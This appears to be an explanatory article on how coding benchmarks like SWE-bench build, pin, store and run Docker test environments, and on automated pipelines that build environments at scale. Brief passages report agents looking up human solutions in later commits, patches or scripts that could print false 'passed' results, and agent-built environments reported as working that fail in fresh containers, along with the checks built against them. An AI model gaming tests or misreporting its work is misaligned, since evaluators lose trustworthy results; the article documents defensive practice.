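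A script named `eval.sh` runs the task's tests under a time limit and prints one marker before their output and another after it. The harness saves the script's output and extracts each test's name and result from the text between the markers. Test programs format their results differently, so the harness has separate parsers for Django, Matplotlib, pytest and dozens of others.

The harness also checks the exit code, a number the test program returns when it finishes. Zero normally means everything passed. If the exit code indicates a failure but the log shows none, the harness rejects the log, because a patch could have printed false "passed" lines. It compares the results with the task's two stored lists of tests only after this check.

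A broken environment can look like a bad patch, so the current harness also searches the logs of failed tasks for environment errors. If it finds "Cannot allocate memory" or "Could not resolve host", it records a likely environment failure. It marks a missing module or a timeout as ambiguous, since the patch may have caused it. These labels do not change the score, so a task with a suspected environment failure still counts as unresolved. This penalizes a model whose patch was correct, but removing such tasks automatically would also discard failures caused by patches that use up all the memory. Someone has to read the log and, if the environment caused the failure, run the task again.

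### What the Django build leaves open

The Dockerfiles and scripts for django\_\_django-13371 look like a complete recipe, but running them on two different days can produce two different images.

Django's own code is the most tightly fixed part. Git, the program that stores the project's history, calculates each commit's ID from the saved files and their history, so the same ID always refers to the same files. Miniconda is nearly as tightly fixed, because the script downloads one named release.

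The script specifies the Python version less exactly, requesting 3.6 without the third number, so conda picks one of the 3.6 releases. This matters little here because Python's developers stopped updating 3.6 in 2021.

The line `asgiref >= 3.3.2` has no upper limit, so pip installs the newest version it considers compatible on the day of the build. The old Python in this environment limits the choice, because pip skips library versions marked as requiring a newer Python. A task that runs on a current version of Python doesn't have this protection. If the developers of one of its libraries rename a function, every patch, including the reference solution, may fail the tests after the next build of the image.

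The versions of the system packages aren't fixed either. The build installs them with apt by name alone, so it gets whatever versions Ubuntu's servers offer at that moment. Even specifying Ubuntu 22.04 doesn't fix them, because that release still receives updates.

Builds can also fail when a package's publisher withdraws it or moves it to another address. Epoch AI could not build 4 of the 2,294 images. Contributors were still repairing the recipes after the move to Docker. The issue index Ecosyste.ms lists one change that pins packages for the tasks from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and another that fixes the dependencies of Flask, a web framework.

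Storing finished images avoids most of these problems because users no longer repeat the build. Epoch AI published a registry of 2,290 images for this reason. But when it announced the registry, every image had only the tag "latest", the usual label for the current image. A publisher can move a tag to another image at any time. The SWE-bench image names in NVIDIA's guide also end in "latest".

Suppose two laboratories test the same model. The first downloads the images in January. In March, the publisher repairs one image and releases the new version under the same name and tag. The second laboratory starts in April and downloads the repaired image, but the first keeps using its January copy because the harness checks for a local copy before downloading. Both would report that they used the same image. The harness's summary file for each run would not show the difference, because it records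 the dataset, the selected tasks and the time, but no fingerprint of the images.

### Degrees of pinning

Pinning means fixing the exact version of everything that could change a test's result. In practice, benchmark builders pin to different degrees:

| How the builder specifies the environment | Example | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version range | `asgiref >= 3.3.2` | The lowest acceptable version | The library itself and everything else |
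| Exact version | `asgiref == 3.3.2` | That library | Other libraries and system packages |
| Lock file | A list of all Python packages with exact versions | All the Python packages | System packages and operating system files |
| Stored image with a tag | `django-13371:latest` | All the files, until someone moves the tag | Which image the tag refers to |
| Stored image with a digest | `django-13371@sha256:…` | All the files | Only what lies outside the image |

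Requesting an exact version of a library can still leave the versions of its dependencies open. For example, installing Django 3.2 also installs sqlparse, a library that Django uses to handle database commands. Django 3.2 sets only a minimum version for sqlparse, so the installer picks a recent one. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. Many lock files also store a fingerprint of each download, so that the installer can reject a file that has changed.

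A lock file for Python packages doesn't usually cover the operating system. Matplotlib's tests, for example, use TeX and the graphics program ImageMagick, which apt installs. A stored image covers these too, because it contains the installed files instead of instructions for obtaining them.

A digest identifies one exact image. Every image has a manifest, a short file that lists a fingerprint for each layer, and the digest is the fingerprint of the manifest. Changing one byte of any file changes its layer's fingerprint, and so changes the manifest and the digest. A harness that requests an image by digest gets either that image or an error.

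If the registry deletes an image, its digest is useless unless someone kept a copy. A digest is also a poor test of whether two images behave alike. The files in an image record when they were created, so two builds of the same recipe usually have different digests even if the software is identical.

Leaving the tag movable can be reasonable because environments contain mistakes. When a publisher repairs an image under the same name, every new user gets the repair automatically, whereas a digest keeps pointing to the faulty image. Epoch AI's evaluations show the drawback of staying on an old version. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, they use dependencies specified in version 2.1.0 of the harness, while the SWE-bench developers have since fixed many faulty tasks for their own leaderboard.

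But a movable tag lets the benchmark change after a score is published, and nobody can tell later which version produced the score. Publishing each repaired set of images under a new version number, with a list of digests, would allow repairs while keeping old scores traceable. The extra work is small compared with building the images.

### What no image can fix

A container has its own files, but it runs on the host computer's processor and memory, uses the host's clock and may have access to the internet. An image fixes none of these, even when the user requests it by digest.

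Processors come in incompatible families. SWE-bench recommends x86_64, the type in most servers, and calls its support for arm64, the type in recent Macs, experimental. Epoch AI built arm64 versions of 1,819 images without testing them. Even within one family, numerical libraries may use different instructions on different processor models, which can change the last digits of a result. A test that requires exact equality could pass on one machine and fail on another.

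Memory and processor time depend on the machine and on what else is running. SWE-bench's harness sets no limit on either when it creates a container, so containers running at the same time compete for them. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* therefore advises users to run fewer than 24 containers at once, and fewer still on a machine with under 32 processor cores.

Other evaluators set limits themselves. NVIDIA's sample settings for SWE-bench give each container 4 GB of memory. For SWE-Bench Pro, Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 8 processors and 16 GB for each task, with 100 minutes for the agent and another 100 for the tests. These limits can change the result, since a test that needs 6 GB would fail under a 4 GB limit.

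The clock affects tests that involve dates. A test that uses a security certificate expiring in June 2027 will pass until then and fail afterwards, even though the image has not changed.

Some projects' tests contact a real website and fail without a network connection, but an agent with a connection might look up the human solution. To prevent this, the Center for AI Safety blocked GitHub's addresses, and Epoch AI blocks the network entirely.

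Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. Typical causes are tests that need the network and project versions that clash with their specified dependencies. Models had solved 11 of those 16 tasks in runs elsewhere, so most of them work in some environment.

Other organisations excluded different sets of tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, although Anthropic later repaired its setup and used all 500. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller. Even so, a one-point gap between two companies' models may partly reflect which tasks each company was able to run.

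### When the benchmark measures speed

A 5% difference in speed between machines matters a great deal when the task is to make a program 5% faster, though it doesn't matter for most tests. Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, collected 102 changes by programmers that sped up or reduced the memory use of pandas, scikit-learn or xarray, three Python libraries for working with data. A model receives the code from before the change and has to improve it without breaking the tests. The benchmark then compares the new code's running time and memory use with the original's.

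Sarıkayak and colleagues store two images for every task, one with the original code and one with the programmer's faster version, and request them by digest. They also fix several things that lie outside an image:

- Every container runs on the same processor core and the same section of memory.
- Every container has a 30 GB memory limit.
- Numerical libraries may use only one thread, so they can't divide a calculation among several cores.

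The measurements still vary within one container because the operating system interrupts the program at unpredictable moments. They also vary between containers because the processor's condition and the position of data in memory differ. Sarıkayak and colleagues therefore start several fresh containers for each measurement and repeat the test inside each one.

They first run the code a few times without recording anything, since early runs are often slow. Next, they choose how many calls to group into one measurement:

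calls per measurement = 0.3 seconds × 1.2 / typical time of one call

The number of calls must be between 5 and 1,000. A function that takes 2 milliseconds is called 0.36 / 0.002 = 180 times, and the median running time counts as one measurement. A very short call is hard to time on its own, and an occasional call slowed by an interruption has little effect on the median.

The harness takes between 5 and 12 such measurements and normally stops once the average is precise enough, meaning that its 90% confidence interval is no wider than 10% of the average. An interval calculated this way would contain the true average in about 90% of repeated experiments. For example, if nine measurements average 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, the relative width is 2 × 1.645 × 5 / (√9 × 100), or about 5.5%, so the harness can stop.

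Finally, Sarıkayak and colleagues compare the improvement with the noise. They calculate the relative width for the original and the new code, both within and between containers, and count a change only if it is at least twice the largest of these four widths. If the largest width is 6%, they would ignore a 10% speed-up, because 10 / 6 is about 1.7, but accept a 15% speed-up.

By this standard, the programmers' own changes produced a measurable speed-up in 93.1% of the tasks. The other seven tasks aren't necessarily faulty, since some of the changes aimed to save memory. But the check can miss small real improvements, so a model that makes many programs slightly faster may get no credit.

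Fixing the test to one core also doesn't guarantee that it stays on the same physical core. Sarıkayak and colleagues ran everything on a MacBook Pro with ten fast processor cores and four slower, energy-saving ones. Docker on a Mac runs its containers inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), so the setting selects a simulated core, and the Mac's operating system can still move that core's work between fast and slow physical ones. Repeating the test in fresh containers should expose much of this variation, but a dedicated Linux server would remove the problem. The results are also ratios between two versions measured on one machine, and the speed-up may differ on another processor.

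### When the version is part of the question

In SWE-bench, the library versions are only part of the setup. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a model can write code for a particular version. Many companies can't upgrade every library as soon as a new version appears, so programmers often have to write for an older one. The benchmark has 328 short Python problems, based on 26 libraries in versions released from 2014 to 2023.

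One of their examples of a renamed function comes from pandas, which handles tables of data. For years, programmers could add the rows of one table to another in either of two ways:

```python
combined = january.append(february)
combined = pd.concat([january, february])
```

In pandas 1.5, both lines produce the same table, although the first also prints a warning. Version 2.0 removed the first form, so the first line stops with an error. The same code should therefore pass in a 1.5 environment and fail in a 2.0 environment, and either result is meaningful only if the version is known.

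Misra and colleagues state the library version in the prompt and install exactly that version in the environment where the tests run. If the prompt omitted the version, a model could write correct code for pandas 1.5 and fail because the tests happened to use 2.0. The tests could also accept code that would crash for the user who asked for it if they ran with a different version from the one in the prompt. To check the problems, Misra and colleagues created a clean Docker container for each one, installed its dependencies and confirmed that all the tests passed.

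The pandas example penalises only outdated code, because `concat` works in both versions. Other problems penalise code that is too new for the required version, so always writing for the newest version is not a safe strategy. For example, PyTorch, a machine-learning library, added a set of mathematical functions called `torch.special` in version 1.10. Code for an earlier version has to do the calculation another way, such as with NumPy.

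Some verdicts depend on a rule in the test as well as on the library's behaviour. In one problem, the model has to draw a violin plot, a chart that shows how values are distributed, with version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`, which Seaborn's developers had deprecated, meaning they advised against using it and planned to remove it. Libraries usually accept deprecated parameters for a while and print a warning, but this test rejected the answer with a message that `bw` should not be used. That is a fair way to check whether the model uses the library's current interface, but it is stricter than checking whether the code runs.

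When Misra and colleagues tested the leading models of early 2025, most of the large commercial ones solved between 48% and 51% of the problems, and the best, OpenAI's o1, solved 51.2%. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. Scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on SWE-bench but only 0.13 with scores on LiveCodeBench, which uses programming-contest problems. This suggests that knowing how libraries have changed is largely separate from skill at solving contest problems, though correlations based on a limited number of models are uncertain.

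Running the code in the right environment helped the models considerably. When an answer failed, Misra and colleagues showed the model the error from a short visible test and let it try again before grading the new answer with hidden tests. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 44.2% to 68.0%. An agent in a SWE-bench container has the same advantage, because it can list the installed versions and run its code before submitting a patch. A model that sees only the issue and a few files has to guess which versions are installed.

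## How are environments built in bulk, and what software is left out?

People wrote the installation recipes for SWE-bench's 12 projects by hand. For each project and range of versions, someone had to find out which Python version to use, which libraries to install and which command runs the tests. Once a recipe works, more tasks from the same project take little extra work, but a new project needs a new recipe. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, argue that this manual work confines such datasets to a few well-known projects.

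### Two early shortcuts

The first attempts to cover more projects shared an environment between tasks instead of building one for each. *R2E* (Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) collected Python projects with at least 40 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and ran standard installation commands on each. A tool searched for unlisted requirements, and the researchers installed some of the difficult projects partly by hand. The result was a single Docker image of more than 400 GB, containing 429 projects.

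Many of these projects had no tests good enough for grading, so Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to write them. They asked it only for test inputs, because models often get the expected outputs wrong. Each test runs the project's original function and the new one on the same inputs and compares the results. For functions that depend only on code in their own file, 52% of these test sets worked, against 35% when the model also had to predict the outputs. After checks on how much of each function the tests exercised, and a manual review, 246 of 9,825 candidate functions became tasks.

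*CodeBenchGen* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2024) changed the code to suit the environment. The researchers asked GPT-4 to make each fragment of GitHub code run on its own in a shared sandbox, with as few edits as possible. GPT-4 could replace a call to an outside service with a simulated one, or a file with a string of text. It also wrote tests and had up to three rounds to repair whatever failed. Finally, the researchers restarted the sandbox, installed all the dependencies together and removed the tasks that no longer ran.

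This method turned 1,931 of 4,079 fragments into tasks and kept 367 of the 408 projects they came from. But the tasks differ somewhat from the projects' own code. In one, the model rewriting the code replaced a class from an external library with one it made up. On average, the rewritten functions shared 83% of their variable names with the originals but had a BLEU score of only 51 out of 100 against them. A high score on such tasks is therefore weaker evidence that a model can work in the real project, which still has its awkward dependencies.

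### An automatic pipeline, step by step

SWE-rebench keeps each project's real code and automates the recipe. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, extended the method from Python to 20 languages. Both datasets are mainly for training models, which needs far more tasks than a benchmark does, but the first also supplies new tasks for a public leaderboard. The two pipelines differ in detail but follow the same course:

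1. **Choose the code changes.** For the first dataset, the researchers started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python projects. They kept those that had been merged, resolved exactly one issue, included tests and changed no more than 15 files. About 153,400 candidates remained.
2. **Choose a commit to install.** They grouped each project's candidates by version, so that 1.2.3 and 1.2.7 both counted as 1.2, and worked out the installation for the latest commit in each group. Later commits often include repairs to the installation.
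3. **Infer the dependencies.** A language model picks out the files most likely to contain instructions, reads them and writes a recipe with the Python version, the libraries, any system packages and the test command.
4. **Build the environment.** A script carries out the recipe. If the installation or the tests crash, the model receives the error log and revises the recipe. Several later systems have the model write the Dockerfile and the test script directly.
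5. **Run the tests before and after the reference solution.** As in SWE-bench, a candidate needs at least one fail-to-pass test. The first pipeline also discards it if the reference solution breaks a test that passed before.
6. **Replay the recipe from the start.** In V2, an agent works out the recipe by trial and error, so the pipeline then installs the project again and reruns the tests to check that the written recipe is complete.
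7. **Store the image.** The first pipeline also records the exact version of every installed package.

The third step involves a lot of guesswork. For bugbear, a tool that looks for likely mistakes in Python code, the model read that the project supports Python 3.6 to 3.10 and chose 3.9 as a "safe middle-ground". It took the installation command and several libraries from the developers' guide. It added pytest, the program that runs the tests, because none of the dependency lists included it. Each guess is reasonable, but only the test runs in the fifth step can show whether the choices work together.

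Starting thousands of builds can also exceed the download limits of public servers. *Behind SWE-rebench* (2025) reports that engineers at Nebius, the company that built the dataset, quickly reached the limits for Python packages, Docker images and Ubuntu, and had to set up their own copies of those servers.

The first pipeline found a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of projects and produced 21,336 tasks, or 14% of the candidates. In a trial on 18 SWE-bench tasks, it set up eight when it could try three recipes for each. Some of the others failed even though the software installed correctly, because the pipeline's general-purpose parsers could not read the output of unusual test programs, such as Django's. An automatic pipeline can therefore leave out Django, which supplies more SWE-bench tasks than any other project.

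### How many candidates survive

For V2, Badertdinov and colleagues published the count at every stage:

| Stage | Pull requests | Kept from previous stage | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 | | 145,306 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 | 29% | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% | 50,797 |
| Come from sufficiently popular and active projects | 583,809 | 72% | 21,692 |
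| Run, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7% | 4,006 |
| Have a clear enough issue | 33,049 | 80% | 3,701 |
| Give the same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% | 3,617 |

The pipeline tried to build environments for 21,692 projects and kept tasks from 3,617, or one in six. It kept 32,079 of the 583,809 candidate changes in those projects, or 5.5%. About one in 920 pull requests in the full collection became a task.

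About 7% of candidates pass the stage where the environment has to work. Only 4,006 of the 21,692 projects (18%) produced any working task. Projects average 27 candidates each, so if the successful ones were typical, they had about 108,000 candidates, of which 41,349 (38%) worked. Multiplying 18% by 38% gives the 7%, so projects that never work are the larger loss. Many candidates also fail in projects where others succeed, probably in part because V2 works out a single recipe from each project's latest task and uses it for all the earlier ones, which may need older software.

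The low yield also increased the build time per task. An average build took 2.7 minutes, but the pipeline needed about 18 builds for every task it kept, or 49 minutes per task. The language model cost only about $0.09 per project, or $1,900 in total, which is six cents per accepted task.

### Agents that keep trying

The original SWE-rebench pipeline follows a fixed sequence in which the model reads some files, writes a recipe and corrects it from error logs. SWE-rebench V2 compares a sequence of this kind with an agent that can run commands in the container and respond to the results. The comparison used 103 tasks with known working installations, and a setup succeeded only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the known installation. With one attempt, the fixed sequence succeeded on 12% of the tasks and the best agent on 27%. With ten attempts, the figures rose to 16% and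 63%. The agent benefits more from retries because it can take a different route each time, whereas the fixed sequence reads much the same files and tends to repeat the same mistake.

The agent nevertheless got only one attempt per project in the full run, to save computing. Many of the projects V2 leaves out could probably be included with more computing.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, spent much more on each environment. One agent explores the project, another writes the Dockerfile, a third writes the test script, and a fourth reads the results and sends corrections to whichever agent made the mistake. The fourth agent also inspects successful runs, because a script can print a success code without running any real tests. The researchers prepared base images for Python 2.7 and for every version from 3.5 to 3.14 to avoid repeated downloads. In about two weeks, 64 machines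 turned 572,114 pull requests into 45,320 environments from 12,800 Python projects, a yield of 7.9%. Construction cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DockSmith*, trained a fairly small open model specifically to build environments, using records of successful builds by a similar team of four agents. Their system also had a controller that stepped in when the agents kept repeating the same failed repair, and a memory of solutions that had worked for other projects. They tested the model on Multi-Docker-Eval, where a model must build a project's environment and succeeds only if the tests change from fail to pass. Training raised its score from 19.5% to 39.7%, slightly above the 37.7% of the best model in the comparison without this training. The other models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

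DockSmith submitted an environment for 58.3% of the tasks, so about a third of the environments it considered finished did not work.

### Why EnvAgent beat ordinary coding agents

*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) compares a specialised system of the same name with two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. EnvAgent first scans the project and the computer's hardware and writes a plan. It then writes a Dockerfile, builds it, summarises the errors and revises the file, repeating this until the environment runs or the system reaches a stopping point. Ordinary scripts do the routine work, such as starting containers and saving logs, so the language models handle only the decisions.

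The researchers tested four language models on 54 projects, 21 of them research software and 33 from Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark covering several programming languages. Each model ran once in EnvAgent and once in its maker's coding agent. Depending on the model, EnvAgent produced executable environments for 36 to 49 projects (66.7% to 90.7%), and the coding agents did so for 20 to 28 (37.0% to 51.9%). Three more models, which ran only in EnvAgent, succeeded on 55.6% to 72.2% of projects.

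"Executable" here means that the image builds and starts, not that the project's tests pass, so these rates are not comparable with the 39.7% on Multi-Docker-Eval. Cheng and colleagues also wrote 2,108 checks, such as whether a tool has the right version or a build command succeeds. EnvAgent averaged 62 out of 100, and the coding agents 24, on a score that combines these checks with the share of executable environments.

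EnvAgent also worked much longer, averaging between 12 and 43 minutes per project depending on the model, while the coding agents finished in less than a minute and a half. With Claude Opus 4, it cost $10.50 per project against $0.58. The coding agents often stopped after one failed attempt, and their instructions asked for a Dockerfile without telling them to build and test it. Telling an ordinary agent to keep going until the build works might close part of the gap.

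Cost does not seem to fully explain success, though. With DeepSeek-V3, EnvAgent succeeded on 72.2% of projects at $0.13 each, while Codex with GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 51.9% at the same cost. Because the models differ, this only suggests that a cheap model can do well if the software around it makes it test its work.

### What a fresh container reveals

An agent may install a missing library by running a command but leave that command out of the installation script. The tests then pass in the agent's container, which has the library, but fail on other computers where the environment is built from the script.

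*BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) measured how often this happens. In its system, a researcher describes the benchmark in ordinary English, and a language model turns the description into search rules and a construction plan. Agents then look for suitable cases and build them in stages. After each stage, the system copies the agent's files into a fresh container, runs them, and sends any errors back to the agent, which must fix them before continuing.

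The researchers asked agents for 50 tasks of each of four kinds, including program repair and compiler tuning, and the agents completed 198. In 108 of these (55%), at least one stage worked in the agent's container but then failed in the fresh one. Of the 170 such failures, 82 occurred because the build relied on something left over in the old container, and in 47 the test script failed in the new environment.

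The 55% means that a pipeline that trusted the agents' own reports would have accepted broken work at some point in more than half of the tasks. A task with one bad stage counts the same as a task with several. The figure does not describe the finished benchmark, because the agents repaired all 108 faulty tasks before the system accepted them.

For comparison, Bouzenia and Pradel gave the same four descriptions to Codex. It delivered 200 tasks at $0.07 each, but only 10 met all their criteria. Of the 91 Codex tasks that were real, suitable, unique and complete, only 30 had an environment that would build. BenchMeUp's tasks cost $0.79 each, and 180 of the 198 met the criteria. Each valid task therefore cost about $0.87 with BenchMeUp and $1.40 with Codex. Both systems used the same inexpensive model for building, but BenchMeUp used the stronger Claude Opus 5 to find candidates and write the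 plan, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

The yields and costs of all these methods are:

| Method | Result | Yield | Building cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E | 246 tasks | 2.5% of functions | |
| CodeBenchGen | 1,931 tasks | 47% of code fragments | |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 tasks | 14% of candidate pull requests | |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 tasks | 5.5% of candidate pull requests | $0.09 per project for the model, plus 26,400 machine-hours |
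| daVinci-Env | 45,320 environments | 7.9% of pull requests | About $20 per environment |
| DockSmith | Over 30,000 environments | 39.7% on Multi-Docker-Eval | |
| EnvAgent (four main models) | 36 to 49 environments | 66.7% to 90.7% of projects | $0.27 to $10.50 per project |
| BenchMeUp | 198 tasks | 60% of attempted candidates | $0.79 per task |

The yields can't be used to rank the methods, because each method starts from a different pool of candidates. BenchMeUp's agents looked for promising candidates before building anything, while V2 tried every pull request that met a few simple rules. The costs also cover different work. V2 works out one recipe per project and reuses it, whereas daVinci-Env writes a Dockerfile and a test script for each task.

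### Which software drops out

The projects that remain are not a random sample. Django alone supplies 37% of SWE-bench's tasks. A model that resolves 80% of the Django tasks and 40% of the tasks from each of the other 11 projects would score 55%, but it would score 43% if each project counted equally. A model could gain several points on SWE-bench by improving only on Django.

Xie and colleagues compared SWE-bench with a sample of 10,000 public Python files. Django was the most common external library in the sample, but this is weak support for its large share of SWE-bench, because the files come from people who use Django to build websites, while the SWE-bench tasks are repairs to Django itself. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine learning libraries, ranked third and fourth, and SWE-bench covers neither.

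Automatic pipelines reach thousands of projects, but their filters favor some kinds of project over others. V2 discards the 71% of pull requests that contain no tests, then most of the rest because they have no linked issue. In the most widely used languages, a project also needs at least 25 stars and 15 closed issues. For JavaScript, this rule keeps 12% of the projects but 73% of the candidate tasks. It greatly reduces the work of building environments, but it removes most of the small projects, where instructions and tests are likely to be poorer and an agent might struggle more.

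Both SWE-rebench datasets include only projects with permissive licences, which let others reuse the code with few conditions. Their list of accepted licences does not include the GPL, which Linux and Git use.

Hardware and outside services exclude other kinds of software:

- **Graphics processors and cloud services.** Jain and colleagues used keywords to remove functions that involve either. Such software can be included at a price, since Cheng and colleagues rented machines with graphics processors for the research projects that needed them.
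- **Passwords and private packages.** The instructions for V2's setup agent tell it to stop if a project needs credentials or a private package store. Much company software does.
- **Systems with several parts.** V2 puts each project in a single container. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that this limits coverage of systems that need separate databases, message queues or other services.
- **Other operating systems.** V2's base images run Linux on ordinary server processors, so an iPhone app that needs Apple's own tools cannot be built in them.

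Slow projects are also at a disadvantage. V2 runs each project's entire test suite before and after applying the reference solution, then repeats the check. If a suite takes an hour, one candidate occupies a machine for several hours, and most candidates fail anyway. A builder with a fixed budget has good reason to set a time limit and skip projects that exceed it.

The difficulty of installation also changes the mix of languages in a dataset. On Multi-Docker-Eval, DockSmith succeeded on 63% of Go tasks and 51% of Python tasks, but only 19% of Java tasks and 16% of C++ tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures to the many different ways Java and C++ projects set up compilers and system libraries. A builder that started with equal numbers of Go and C++ candidates and had these success rates would produce about four Go tasks for every C++ task.

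### How far multilingual benchmarks widen the coverage

SWE-PolyBench adds Java, JavaScript and TypeScript to SWE-bench's Python. Multi-SWE-bench covers seven languages, and experts checked its tasks by hand. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages, according to *SWE-Replay* (2026). V2 covers the most languages, 20, including Julia, OCaml and Swift, but Python and Go together make up 42% of its tasks.

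A model's Python score is a poor estimate of how well it will do in another language. Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven models on 300 V2 tasks, 60 in each of five languages. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, solved 36% of the Python tasks, 29% of the Rust tasks, 19% of the Scala tasks and 15% of the Go tasks. All seven did worse on Scala than on Python. Part of the difference may be due to some languages having harder issues or more faulty tests, and 60 tasks per language is a small sample.

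Adding languages does little to close the other gaps. V2 excludes a web shop whose payment service, database and warehouse software run on separate machines, whether the shop is written in Python, Java or Go. Badertdinov and colleagues plan to extend their pipeline to such systems.

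## What does it cost to store and run the environments?

Running an execution-based benchmark requires disk space for the images, time to download or build them, computing time for the tests, and inference for the model being tested. Disk space used to be a serious obstacle for SWE-bench users, but better packing of the images has cut the space needed by about 90%. With a leading commercial model, inference now costs far more than the rest.

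### Why one benchmark has several sizes

Published sizes for the full set of SWE-bench images range from 684 GiB to 3,129 GiB before any attempt to shrink them. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) The gap comes mostly from whether a layer shared by several images is counted once or once per image. Docker stores it only once. If two images share a 3 GB layer and each adds 0.3 GB of its own, they occupy 3.6 GB together, but adding up their individual sizes gives 6.6 GB.

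Epoch AI got 3,129 GiB by adding up every image in full, and 684 GiB by counting each shared layer once. The harness's developers reported about 2,000 GB (roughly 1,860 GiB), which matches neither count, and Epoch AI's engineer could not find its source. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) gives another figure, 1.2 TB.

Reported sizes also differ because a registry stores layers in compressed form and the user's computer unpacks them. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) gives the size of the 500 SWE-bench Verified images as 106 GiB compressed and 240 GiB unpacked. Epoch AI reports 189 GiB for the same 500 tasks.

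The programming language affects storage too. According to Yang and colleagues, the 517 JavaScript tasks in SWE-bench Multimodal also need 1.2 TB, over four times as much per task as SWE-bench. They attribute this to JavaScript's package tools, which take up more space than Python's.

### Shrinking the images

Epoch AI reduced the total size of the SWE-bench images from 684 GiB to 67 GiB, mainly by moving shared files into the environment images. The images for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the benchmark, shrank from 189 GiB to 30 GiB.

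Most of the saving for Django came from a single change. In the image for django\_\_django-13371, the top layer, which belongs to that task alone, took up 330 MB. Of this, 291 MB was the project's recorded history. If all 850 Django tasks had a top layer of this size, the layers would need:

850 × 330 MB ≈ 280 GB

Once the 12 environment images held the project and its history, the task's own layer shrank to 40 MB. The same calculation then gives:

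850 × 40 MB + 12 × 330 MB ≈ 34 GB + 4 GB = 38 GB

This estimate extrapolates from one measured task, so the true totals will differ, but probably not by much, because the history took up most of the space and every Django build had copied nearly the same history. Moving the large system packages similarly shrank one Matplotlib task's top layer from 1,900 MB to 110 MB.

The 40 MB layer still holds a full copy of Django's current files. The shared layer contains the newest version of the project, and the task needs an old one, so Docker stores the old files again. LogicStar avoided this duplication by putting each project's tasks in date order and building each image on top of the previous one, so that each task adds only the files that changed since the task before it. Docker allows at most 125 layers in an image, so LogicStar split Django's tasks into two chains.

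This plan almost failed because of how Git stores history. Git packs thousands of saved files into one large file, and when it repacks them, Docker treats the result as a new file and stores all several hundred megabytes of it. LogicStar therefore repacked the history so that each task adds one small file containing only the new commits. Its images also leave out commits made after each task's starting point, because agents have looked up the human solutions in such commits.

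LogicStar also removed leftover installers and download caches, which brought the 500 unpacked images down to 31 GiB, almost the same size as Epoch AI's version. It then compressed all the layers together, with similar ones side by side, into a single 5 GiB archive. Compression takes about ten minutes on 100 cores, while decompression takes about forty seconds on one. The archive makes the images much quicker to download, but they still take up 31 GiB once unpacked. Chaining the images also makes repairs harder, because changing an early image can mean rebuilding all the later ones.

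### Disk space or waiting time

SWE-bench's harness lets users choose which images to keep after a run. Keeping more of them takes more space but saves building them again. SWE-bench gives these figures, with times for grading finished patches for the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite:

| Setting | Images kept | Disk space | Time on 16 cores | Time on 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `none` or `base` | None, or only the base image | About 120 GB during the run | | |
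| `env` (default) | Base and environment images | About 100 GB | About 30 minutes | About 50 minutes |
| `instance` | All images | About 2,000 GB | About 15 minutes | About 15 minutes |

With the original images, the fastest setting saves 15 to 35 minutes per run but needs a very large disk. Epoch AI's smaller images largely remove this trade-off, because by its count the whole set takes up less space than the default setting does.

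The first run on a new machine takes longer because the images have to be built or downloaded. Building the SWE-bench Verified images can take several hours and about 280 GB, according to Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made evaluations. Downloading them can be even slower, since LogicStar reports that Docker's public registry allowed 100 downloads per six hours without an account, so fetching 500 images could take 30 hours. A paid account cut this to between half an hour and several hours, and LogicStar's archive takes about five minutes to download and unpack. The difference matters most to teams that rent a fresh machine for every evaluation, because they have to prepare the images each time.

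### How long the tests take

Running the tests usually takes a small part of the total time. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed each stage while training a small model on coding tasks, with 128 Docker containers running at once. On average, preparing a container took 89 seconds, the model worked for 277 seconds, and grading took 15 seconds. They limited the model to 300 seconds per task, so grading would take an even smaller share with a model that works longer.

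Epoch AI ran all of SWE-bench Verified in 62 to 73 minutes on one machine with 32 cores and 128 GB of memory, including the time the models spent solving the tasks. Many tasks ran at once, so the average was about 8 seconds per task. Each run used 100 to 150 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write, or about 2 million a minute. Most model providers limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute, so a customer with a limit below that rate would wait longer on the same machine.

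Those runs used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and capped each task at 300,000 tokens. Newer models often work longer. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists an average of 9 minutes and 37 seconds per task for Claude Opus 5. At that pace, 500 tasks would take 80 hours if run one at a time, or about two and a half hours with 32 running at once, the most Inspect Evals recommends.

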